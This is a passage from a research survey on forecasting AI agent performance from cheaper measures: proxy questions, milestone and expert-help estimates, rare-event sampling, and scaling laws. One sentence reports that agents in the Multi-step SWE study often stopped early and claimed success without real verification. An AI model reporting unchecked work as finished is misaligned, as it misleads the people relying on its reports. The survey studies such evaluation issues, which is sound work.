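Another reason the bug-location questions are nearly useless is that the 14 models scored between 22% and 34%, when guessing among the four options would earn 25%. The wrong options overlap the right one, so a model may find the bug and still miss the exact lines where the official edit begins and ends. Questions about which patch fixes the bug separate the models much better, with scores from 24% to 66%.

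### Scoring every word of an expert's solution

APTBench scores one decision at a time. Patel and colleagues, whose comparison of 18 reasoning models showed how little ordinary loss reveals, instead score the model at every token of a solution. The model reads a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and predicts each next token. The method compares each prediction with the expert's token. It might record whether that token was among the model's five most likely guesses, or how uncertain the model was.

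Each proxy is a weighted average over the solution,

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the measurement at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight, which may be larger for rare tokens or for places where the model hesitates. Ten measurements and eight weightings give 80 proxies from a single reading. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still find the expert's steps likely once it sees them, so these numbers can improve while its test score is zero.

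To test the method, Patel and colleagues fitted a combination of the proxies using four reasoning tests and 60% of the models. They then used it to rank all 18 models, including those used for fitting, on two other tests. Over many such splits, the average Spearman correlation was 0.81, more than twice the figure for loss on web text. The best single proxy reached 0.54 and a combination of three reached 0.78.

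They also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training run to forecast its scores on ten easier tests at step 1.4 million. Their forecasts had a mean RMSE of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from training computation. Their method was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten tests.

None of this yet shows that the method works for agents, and Patel and colleagues list agent tests among the things they have not tried. A successful agent transcript could serve as the expert solution, but much of it is output from the computer. Predicting that output is a different skill from choosing a good command, so someone would have to decide which tokens to score.

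A model reading an expert's transcript also never has to deal with its own mistakes. The same is true of APTBench, where the steps before each question come from a successful run. A model that knows what a competent agent would do next may still get stuck after it issues a bad command, as GPT-4 often did in METR's sample of failed runs.

A proxy that can choose between datasets for one kind of model may be no help in choosing between models from different companies. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* introduces a related method, rBridge, which weights each token of a strong model's reasoning by that model's confidence in it. In a test that used small models trained on 25 different datasets to predict which datasets would be best for a larger model, rBridge put 80.8% of the pairs in the right order. But when Patel and colleagues applied it to their 18 models from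 different families, its average correlation with test results was only 0.33, slightly worse than plain loss.

### A hundred questions picked from 60,000

Once a model has been through post-training, it can take any ordinary test, and the difficulty is to find the questions that matter. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, let the data choose. They collected the answers of 14 recent models to questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, which contain about 59,700 questions between them. They then looked for 100 that would predict each of four agent benchmarks:

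- GAIA, in which an agent browses the web and uses tools to answer questions
- SWE-bench Verified
- SWE-bench Multimodal, which has software issues with screenshots and other images
- SWT-Bench, in which an agent writes tests that expose a reported bug.

All the agent scores came from the same scaffold, OpenHands, so differences in scaffolding don't muddy the comparison.

The selection uses two numbers for each question. *Relevance* is $|\rho_i|$, the size of the Spearman correlation between the models' results on question $i$ and their scores on the agent benchmark. *Leverage*, $h_i$, measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results. One group of questions consists of those with the highest relevance, and another of those with the highest product $h_i|\rho_i|$. The method fits a regression to each group and mixes the two predictions:

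$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_{L} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{G}$$

where $\hat{y}_L$ comes from the relevance group, $\hat{y}_G$ from the other, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. To allow for luck in the agent scores, Song and colleagues fit the regressions to many versions of each score, made by redrawing the benchmark's tasks at random.

With so many questions and so few models, there is a serious risk that some questions will look relevant by chance. Suppose every question split 13 models at random, with six right and seven wrong. About 70 of the 59,700 questions would still separate the six strongest or the six weakest models from the rest. A method that considered only relevance would score those questions very highly.

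Song and colleagues guard against this by leaving out one model at a time. They choose the questions and fit the regressions using only the other 13, then predict the left-out model's score.

| Target benchmark | Average error, in points | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
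| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

This is much better evidence than the APTBench correlations, because the predictions are for models left out of the fit. Results from Lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits weights in one step, show why this kind of test is needed. When fitted to all 14 models, Lasso reproduced their SWE-bench Verified scores with an error of 0.00 points. On left-out models, its error was 2.8 points and its Spearman correlation was 0.15.

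Lasso could barely rank the 14 models, yet it missed by less than three points on average, so their scores must have been rather similar. This makes PACE's error of 2.1 points less impressive than it sounds. PACE puts about one pair of models in five in the wrong order on this benchmark, and its ranking depends heavily on the redrawing of tasks. Without that step, the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

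Predicting a left-out model is easier than predicting the next generation. When Claude Opus 4.6 is left out, Opus 4.5 is still among the other 13 models, and Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT 5.2 Codex also have close relatives in the set. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used for fitting, and they advise refreshing the set periodically. Fitting the method on older models and predicting newer ones would be a harder and more useful test. Song and colleagues also tuned settings such as $\lambda$ on left-out models. If they computed the final errors on those same models, the errors are somewhat too low.

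### What the saving amounts to

At the prices Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, so all 500 cost about $595. PACE's 100 replacement questions cost roughly a dollar. Song and colleagues estimate that running a random sample of the real agent tasks costs about 100 times as much as PACE for predictions of the same quality. With 25 questions, PACE has an average error of 4.0 points, nearly as good as with 100.

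Building the proxy is much more expensive than using it. At the same prices, putting one model through the whole pool of questions would cost about $890, which is more than running SWE-bench Verified itself. The team also needs full agent scores for every model used in the fit. PACE therefore makes sense for someone who expects to test many more models, or who can reuse published results. (The formulas leave some doubt about the saving, too. For the leverage group they use a new model's results on the entire pool, although Song and colleagues state that it has to answer only the chosen 100.)

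The PACE paper also suggests using the method to track checkpoints during training. But the 14 models are all finished products near the frontier, and questions that distinguish between them may not work for partly trained models.

Of the 100 questions in PACE's set for SWE-bench Verified, 34 come from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from images, and 29 come from VisualPuzzles, even though SWE-bench Verified involves neither skill. Song and colleagues explain that such questions separate frontier models sharply, whereas most of the models can already answer the planning and coding questions.

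A simpler explanation may be that a question with a picture partly tests whether a model accepts images. Several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, work only with text. Accepting images could correlate with software skill in this group just because of which companies built the models. If so, the forecast would be wrong for a text-only model that was excellent at repairing software, and it would be a mistake to train a model on visual puzzles in the hope of better software repair.

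### From one function call to a long task

PACE selected questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) at about the rate a random draw would. BFCL is the best-known test of single function calls, which would seem to be the most natural stand-in for tool use. Its questions make up 9% of the pool PACE drew on and 30 of the 400 selected, or 7.5%. PACE chose 11 of them for GAIA, 7 for SWE-bench Multimodal, 12 for SWE-bench Verified and none for SWT-Bench. Questions from PlanBench, a test of planning, make up 7% of the pool and 31% of the selection.

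Agents still need function calling, since a model that could not write a valid call would fail all four benchmarks. But the 14 models are probably all good enough at it that the remaining differences do little to predict which is the better agent. BFCL might predict agent performance much better among weaker models.

APTBench also helps test whether skill at single calls carries over to long work, because it has base models write the next command in both short and long contexts. The installation questions have under 4,000 tokens of context, and the bug repairs have between 32,000 and 128,000. If the skill carried over, the two scores should rise together, but their correlation across the 14 models is −0.01. This is largely due to GLM-4.5's suspicious zero on the bug repairs, and without that model the correlation is 0.34. It rises to 0.68 if Gemma3-27B, which also did unusually badly on the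 bug repairs, is excluded too. The two scores are probably linked, but a team that had only the short questions would have badly misjudged two models.

Both of those scores still measure one call at a time. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer over many turns while it looks things up, changes records and follows a company's rules. Running the same models on BFCL and τ²-bench with the same scaffold would test directly whether single-call scores predict performance on such work. Qin, Xi and colleagues used ordinary tests in place of BFCL and found little connection. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did poorly on EvalPlus but very well on the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench.

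Results on single steps probably overstate how well a model will do on whole tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps, and from the second step on the agent has to build on code it wrote or changed itself. Nine frontier models attempted every task four times, and an attempt counted as solved only if every step earned full credit. The models often passed individual steps but seldom solved a whole task.

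Success rates multiply over many steps, which explains part of this gap. But agents also often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. No single-call test could reveal this pattern, because a test can catch it only if the agent decides when it has finished.

### Shrinking the task but keeping the loop

Another way to save money is to keep the agent's loop but make the task smaller. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, proposes that long tasks depend on a few simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. The researchers wrote programs that generate small tasks for each ability. Because the programs can keep producing new versions, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

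One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. Three other small tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes only about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds, so an agent's behaviour in a short episode may be a good predictor of its performance in a long one.

The adaptability test's correlation of 0.95 is higher than PACE's held-out correlations, but it is weaker evidence. Even with ten models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. The test is also the best of several, and the best result from a batch of small tests tends to overstate performance on new models. PACE faced the same problem with its thousands of questions, so its results on left-out models are stronger evidence than its fit.

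Brown and colleagues used the small tests to predict agents' SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct but had large error bars, and a wide enough range will contain the right score without showing which of two models is better. The tests also need a model that can already act in a loop, so they suit finished agents better than base models. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest testing more models on more generated tasks.

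## What can be measured while models still fail almost every agent task?

An agent that succeeds once in 200 tries will fail 100 tries in a row about 61% of the time. It then scores zero, just like an agent that could never do the task, even though a slightly better successor might succeed regularly. Researchers have tried to tell such agents apart by breaking tasks into stages, giving the agent measured amounts of help, sampling huge numbers of answers, and fine-tuning weak models on the task.

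### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, by Phuong and colleagues, introduced the *milestone method*. An evaluator splits the task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The agent then makes many tries at each stage, starting as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and the evaluator multiplies the success rates:

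$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose an agent has to find a faulty program, repair it and install it on a server, and its chances of completing these stages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It will complete the whole task 1% of the time, and there is a 37% chance that 100 full runs would all fail. If each stage is tested 100 times and the success rates are multiplied, the estimate is zero only if the agent fails all 100 tries at some stage. Even for the hardest stage, the chance of that is about 1 in 38,000. This testing takes about as much work as 100 full runs, because each try covers only part of the task.

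Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, work out how much precision this adds. With $N$ tries per stage, the variance of the estimate, as a fraction of $p^2$, is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

for full runs. In the example the first sum is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and the second term is 99, so the typical error falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4.

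The product of the separate rates describes the current model and does not yet forecast the next one. But a forecaster can extrapolate the separate rates, like success rates per step, while almost every full run still fails.

### Checking the estimates against full runs

Højmark's team tested the milestone method on ten tasks in which agents used a command line, ran Python code and solved logic and mathematics problems. Four of the tasks were adapted from GAIA. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. The team measured the real success rate from 100 full runs per task and calculated the milestone estimate from 100 tries per stage. Each try at a later stage continued from one of the agent's own successful tries at the previous stage, whereas DeepMind had started its agents from human-written solutions.

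The estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order. They were 1.7 points too low on average, and only one real rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, the method underestimated all ten success rates, by 14 points on average. The table gives these results in percent, along with those of a second method that uses expert help.

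| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate | Its upper limit | Estimate from expert help | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it, edit it again | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Time a run to the Moon at a marathon runner's pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 25 |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 29 |
| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 5.0 | 40 |
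| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 1.7 | 48 |
| Write a Collatz script and reuse its output | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 76 |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 0.4 | 79 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 0.2 | 91 |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 5.5 | 95 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 96 |

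Seven of the ten actual success rates lie above the method's upper limit. Two of them, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, exceed it by less than two points, which could be due to chance because 100 full runs measure a success rate only to within about four points either way. The other five exceed it by too much for chance to explain.

The main cause is that agents can solve a task without passing every milestone in order. In the folder puzzle, 46% of full runs passed every milestone in order, but 79% ended with the right answer. An agent may complete stages in a different order, guess a result it failed to work out, or use a method the evaluator did not expect. In one problem, the evaluators expected the calculation to be in kilometres per hour, but an agent used marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, so the bias is probably worse for tasks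 like debugging a large program, where an agent can often fix the faults in any order.

The estimate also depends on where each stage starts. On the program-editing task, it was 30 times too low. Only seven of the 100 first-stage tries had succeeded, and their poor solutions made the second stage harder. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, somewhat above the real rate.

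This was also the only task on which success was rare, which is the case the method is meant for. Testing the method on more such tasks is hard, because checking an estimated success rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of full runs.

### When every try fails

DeepMind also used the method to put an upper limit on success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines its results on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided tries at every stage, and DeepMind reported a 97.5% probability that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 times.

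Ten tries at each of four stages take about as much effort as ten full runs. If ten full runs had all failed, the same kind of calculation would have given an upper limit of about 28%. The reported limit is lower partly because DeepMind assumed, separately for each stage, that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Before any tries, that assumption puts the expected success rate for the whole task at one in 16, compared with one in two for a task treated as a single stage.

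The limit also applies to one run, while a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the DeepMind record to calculate how many tries at single stages an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. With a success rate of $q$ per stage and $B$ tries, the chance of finishing is roughly $Bq^4$ in the first case and $(Bq)^4/24$ in the second, when these numbers are small. An agent that saves its work to disk is closer to the second case.

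Both figures depend on the agent doing no better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points, and on no hidden condition linking the stages. Suppose two stages both succeed when the agent chooses a certain approach, which it does 10% of the time, and fail otherwise. Separate tests would give a 10% success rate for each stage, and multiplying them would predict 1% for the whole task, but the agent would finish it 10% of the time. Nobody can tell from the test record whether such a link exists.

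### Converting an expert's help into a success rate

When an agent could not get through the milestones, DeepMind's evaluators turned to *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model proposes $N$ possible actions, and a program ranks them by the probability the model gave them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that looks useful. If that action is in place $i$, the evaluator counts the help as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of information. Each bit halves the estimate, so over $k$ steps

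$$p \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

Picking the first proposal multiplies the estimate by 1/2, picking the second by 1/6 and picking the third by 1/12. If the expert picked the first, first and second proposals in three steps, the agent's estimate would be 1/24, or about 4%.

The factor for each step is at most 1/2, even if every proposal would have worked, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimate below 0.1%. The estimate for the doubling task in the table was 0.4%, which matches eight first choices in a row (1/256), but the agent solved the task 96% of the time.

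Højmark and colleagues had the model propose 16 actions at each step and averaged the estimates from up to three assisted runs per task. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks, even though the team left failed assisted runs out of the average, which tends to raise it. The estimates also had little relation to the real success rates. For example, the estimate for the program-editing task, which the agent solved 3% of the time, was twice the estimate for the doubling task.

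Adding a trivial last step to a task, such as printing a line of text, halves the estimated success rate but barely changes how often the agent succeeds. A long easy task and a short hard one can therefore have the same number of bits, so no table for converting bits into actual success rates can fix the method.

A more sensible approach is for the expert to find the share of proposed actions at each step that would make progress, then multiply the shares. The same researchers tried this on their ten tasks and got much closer to the real rates, with estimates of 98% for the doubling task and 65% for the Collatz task. But the method gave 24% for the freon task, where the real rate was 91%, and an expert still has to read every proposal.

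### Concentrating on promising runs

Højmark and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for studying rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted weighted ensemble sampling to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model generates many answers in parallel, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At intervals, a program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare result. It copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, then divides each group's total weight equally among the answers now in it. The estimated probability of the rare result is the total weight of the answers that end in it.

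Suppose one promising answer has a weight of 0.01, and the program copies it ten times, giving each copy a weight of 0.001. If three copies reach the result, they add 0.003 to the estimate. Unlike milestones, the groups do not rule out any route to success. If the program measures progress badly, the estimate is noisier but still right on average.

Liu's team applied this to safety problems, such as estimating the chance that a model writes a toxic story, not to agents. For an agent, the program would have to copy the text and also the computer, including its files and running programs. That is easy enough in a sealed test environment but impossible on a live website.

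Researchers have also tried related methods on text first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, which is closely related to the milestone method. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model to make a rare output common and then correct for the alteration. This worked on two small models for events as rare as one in a billion.

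### Sampling until an answer is right

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it has given $r$ correct answers, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ samples, the score is $r/K$. The team stops at about 100,000 samples, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

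These tiny rates are useful for forecasting if they rise in a regular way. Hu and colleagues propose that the success rate of a model with $M$ parameters follows

$$P = e^{-cM^{-\alpha}}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task. On a graph of $\log(-\log P)$ against $\log M$, this is a straight line. The team trained two series of models on different data, fitted the curve to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. The most accurate version fits a curve to each question separately. For questions that the small models almost never pass, it also uses the loss on the correct answer.

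The abstract highlights a forecast for HumanEval that was off by only 0.05% of the actual score. The same version was off by 3% on HumanEval with the other series of models, 2% on a test about dates and 19% on a test of guessing films from emoji. These are still good forecasts, given that the actual scores on the last two tests were below 0.4%. But they extrapolate only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and about 2.6 times the computation.

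The scores overestimate the true success rates. If a model passes a question once in 1,000 samples and $r$ is 1, the average score is about 0.007, seven times the true rate, because early lucky answers raise the average so much. With $r = 2$, the average is about twice the true rate, and using $1/(K-1)$ instead would remove the error. The forecasts may still hold, because the same inflation affects the small models and the large one.

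A more serious problem for agents is that the curve may have the wrong shape. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the curve, the whole task does not. Its success rate improves quickly at first as the easy steps get better, then more slowly because the hardest step limits it. A forecaster who drew a straight line through an agent's early results would therefore predict too much progress. On five of eight puzzles with unusual patterns, by contrast, progress sped up as models grew, so a straight line would predict too little. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 samples.

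PassUntil has been used for short answers, and the team tested it on writing code and text without tools. Agent runs are far more expensive. Song and colleagues' prices imply a cost of $1.19 per SWE-bench Verified task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, the first success on a single task would cost about $1,200 on average if the agent solves it once in 1,000 tries, and $119,000 if it solves it once in 100,000.

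Testing separate steps can take less compute than running full attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step by running a random selection of steps before the full attempt. This suits its task, a disk puzzle, because the error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle grew. Steps in a software repair are much less alike, and an evaluator cannot set up the 40th step without knowing what the agent did in the first 39.

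Another way to save money is to take a few samples of each task and extrapolate to many. An average success rate isn't enough for this. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time on every task, it will solve about 63% of the tasks at least once in 100 tries. If it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others, it will still have solved only 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for how success rates vary between tasks, and using it to calculate

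$$\text{share solved within } k \text{ tries} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

where the average runs over the fitted distribution of $p$. The forecast depends heavily on the part of the curve near zero, where a few samples per task reveal least. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) meets the same difficulty with harmful answers. It could predict how often deployed models would face especially dangerous queries that had not appeared in testing, but its forecasts became far too low when it used a distribution that moderately underestimated the extremes.

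### Fine-tuning weak models to see what stronger ones will do

Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and more training examples let still weaker models succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measures this shift and extrapolates back to predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

1. They take checkpoints of a small model and fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data.
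2. For each amount of data $D$, they find the pre-training loss $E(D)$ at which performance starts to rise above its floor.
3. They fit the curve $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants.
4. They set $D$ to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted loss at which a model will begin to succeed from the prompt alone.

The team fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The larger models already existed, so this was a backtest. The method predicted emergence on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. None of the four is an agent task. On GSM8K, one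 prediction failed even though another that used weaker models had succeeded, so the higher figures may be partly luck.

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true threshold, a margin that can correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a hard programming test, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of problems. The researchers predicted that the threshold was 0.15 nats below that model's loss, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because no larger model trained on the same data was available.

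The prediction also covers only the point where performance starts to rise, not how fast it rises afterwards. A safety team would learn roughly when an ability might appear but not when it would become reliable.

Applying the method to agents would require training examples of the target task, probably transcripts of successful runs. The early T-Eval scores of Bo-Wen Zhang's fine-tuned models are somewhat encouraging, but they do not cover whole tasks. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills in a single task.

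## Do general benchmark scores predict agent scores across models?

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on ordinary tests when they release it, and agent scores often come later. A forecaster can work out how the two kinds of score are related across many existing models, then use a new model's ordinary scores to predict how good an agent it will be. PACE needs a model's answers to chosen questions, but the methods below need only its total scores, which are free once published.

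### Observational scaling laws, step by step

A traditional scaling law relates training computation to performance within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Most families have only three to five sizes, so each curve has few points. One family's curve also doesn't fit another, because some developers train more capable models with the same computation. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced computation with scores on ordinary tests, which let them put many families on one curve.

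1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. For agents, the table has 27 chat models and seven tests: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA and three tests of common-sense reasoning (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande).
2. They reduce the columns to *principal components*. The first principal component is the single weighted sum of test scores that captures most of the variation among models. The second captures most of what remains, and so on. If $B_m$ is the list of model $m$'s scores and $\gamma$ holds the weights, its component scores are $S_m = \gamma B_m$.
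3. They fit an S-shaped curve from the components to the agent score:

$$Y_m = (1-h) + h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

Here $Y_m$ is the agent score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ holds one slope per component, $\alpha$ is a constant and $1-h$ is the lowest possible score.

4. They hide the strongest models, fit the curve on the rest and predict the hidden scores.

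Three components captured about 98.6% of the variation among the chat models. In a larger set of 77 base models, the first component alone captured nearly 80%. The first component is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mostly programming.

Within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and a linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9$). The component can therefore substitute for training computation, even for GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose developers have not disclosed how much they used.

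On several BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the method fitted curves to weaker models and successfully predicted where stronger ones would start to succeed. These predictions were much more accurate than those from curves based on training compute. Plotting dozens of models on one curve showed that the apparent jumps were steep but smooth slopes.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Claude 2

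To test predictions of agent scores, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. They fitted the curves to models weaker than GPT-3.5, which scored more than ten points below the held-out ones. They describe the predictions as accurate but give the errors only in plots.

This is a real backtest, and it extrapolates to stronger models, which is harder than predicting a mid-ranked one. But it includes only three held-out scores, two of them GPT-4's. When the team held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead of a tenth, the predictions were somewhat too low.

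The fitted curves can be rewritten as weights on the original test scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted sum then goes into the logistic function.

| Test | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 | 2.28 |
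| Constant | −6.37 | −5.06 |

HumanEval, the Python test, has the largest weight on both benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 87% on it, and the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 32%. That difference adds 1.46 to GPT-4's sum for AgentBench, and the other tests together add less than 1.

The remaining weights are harder to believe. MMLU matters a lot for AgentBench and not at all for AgentBoard, while GSM8K does the opposite, although both benchmarks are broad mixtures of agent tasks. All seven weights come from three fitted slopes, and the tests correlate so strongly that a small change in the data can move weight from one test to another. HumanEval's importance is more credible because it appears in the results for both benchmarks.

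The formulas also cap the forecasts at 0.62 on AgentBench and 59% on AgentBoard, which a model would get with perfect scores on all seven tests. Once the best models all score near the top of the ordinary tests, their forecasts can barely rise. Anyone using the method today would have to replace the old tests with harder ones and fit new curves.

### The registered forecasts did not get an agent test

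Ruan and colleagues published these formulas in May 2024 as predictions for future models and promised to check them after four months. In September they reported results for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. They described the forecasts for school mathematics without worked reasoning as "a bit off", though these were still better than forecasts based on compute.

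All 20 were base models, and the update contains no new agent scores, although the team had registered formulas for both agent benchmarks. The prospective evidence therefore covers short questions only. For agents, the study offers a backtest on three scores. (Other forecasters have since added release dates to the method.)

### What does the first component measure?

A component that explains 80% of the variation may reflect model size more than general intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the first component is mostly a proxy for a model's number of parameters. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, so size creates the largest shared pattern in the scores, which is what the first component captures. Principal components also don't account for measurement error, so they partly fit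 the noise in the tests.

Kearns proposes an alternative in which a language model's size influences a few underlying skills and those skills determine its scores, allowing for error. On results from a public leaderboard, Kearns's approach predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than observational scaling laws did. The tests were parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems, so the improvement may not carry over to agents.

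A general benchmark score that stands in for model size can still be useful to a forecaster. If larger models do better on both exams and agent tasks, size will predict agent scores quite well across a mixed group of models. It will predict poorly between two models of similar size when only one has trained on agent work.

Researchers also disagree on how many components there are. Ruan and colleagues cite one study that found a single factor and another that found three. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to samples that do not meet the requirements of factor analysis, including a broad enough range of tests. A component describes the models and tests in the table, so changing them can change the component.

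### From a capabilities index to METR's time horizon

Few models have taken all the same tests, which is a problem for any method that starts from a full table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

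Ho and colleagues then tested whether capability predicts METR's 50% time horizon. They fitted a straight line from $C_m$ to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%. The $R^2$ was 0.85, and the fitted relation was

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.85 can still leave sizeable errors. If models' horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of three, the forecasts would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, since $3^{\sqrt{0.15}} \approx 1.5$.

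The combined index predicted METR's results better than most single benchmarks did. Eighteen benchmarks shared enough models with METR for a comparison, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The index includes SWE-bench Verified and other agent benchmarks as well as exams, so part of its success comes from using some agent tests to predict another.

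The formula can be checked against individual models. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which METR put at about 4, and 108 minutes for o3, which Kwa and colleagues put at about 110. But for Claude Opus 4 it gives 43 minutes. tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures as about 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 90 for o3. The index had o3 far ahead, while METR found the two close together. (The settings may not match exactly, since both models can run with different amounts of reasoning.)

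### Forecasts for models METR had not yet measured

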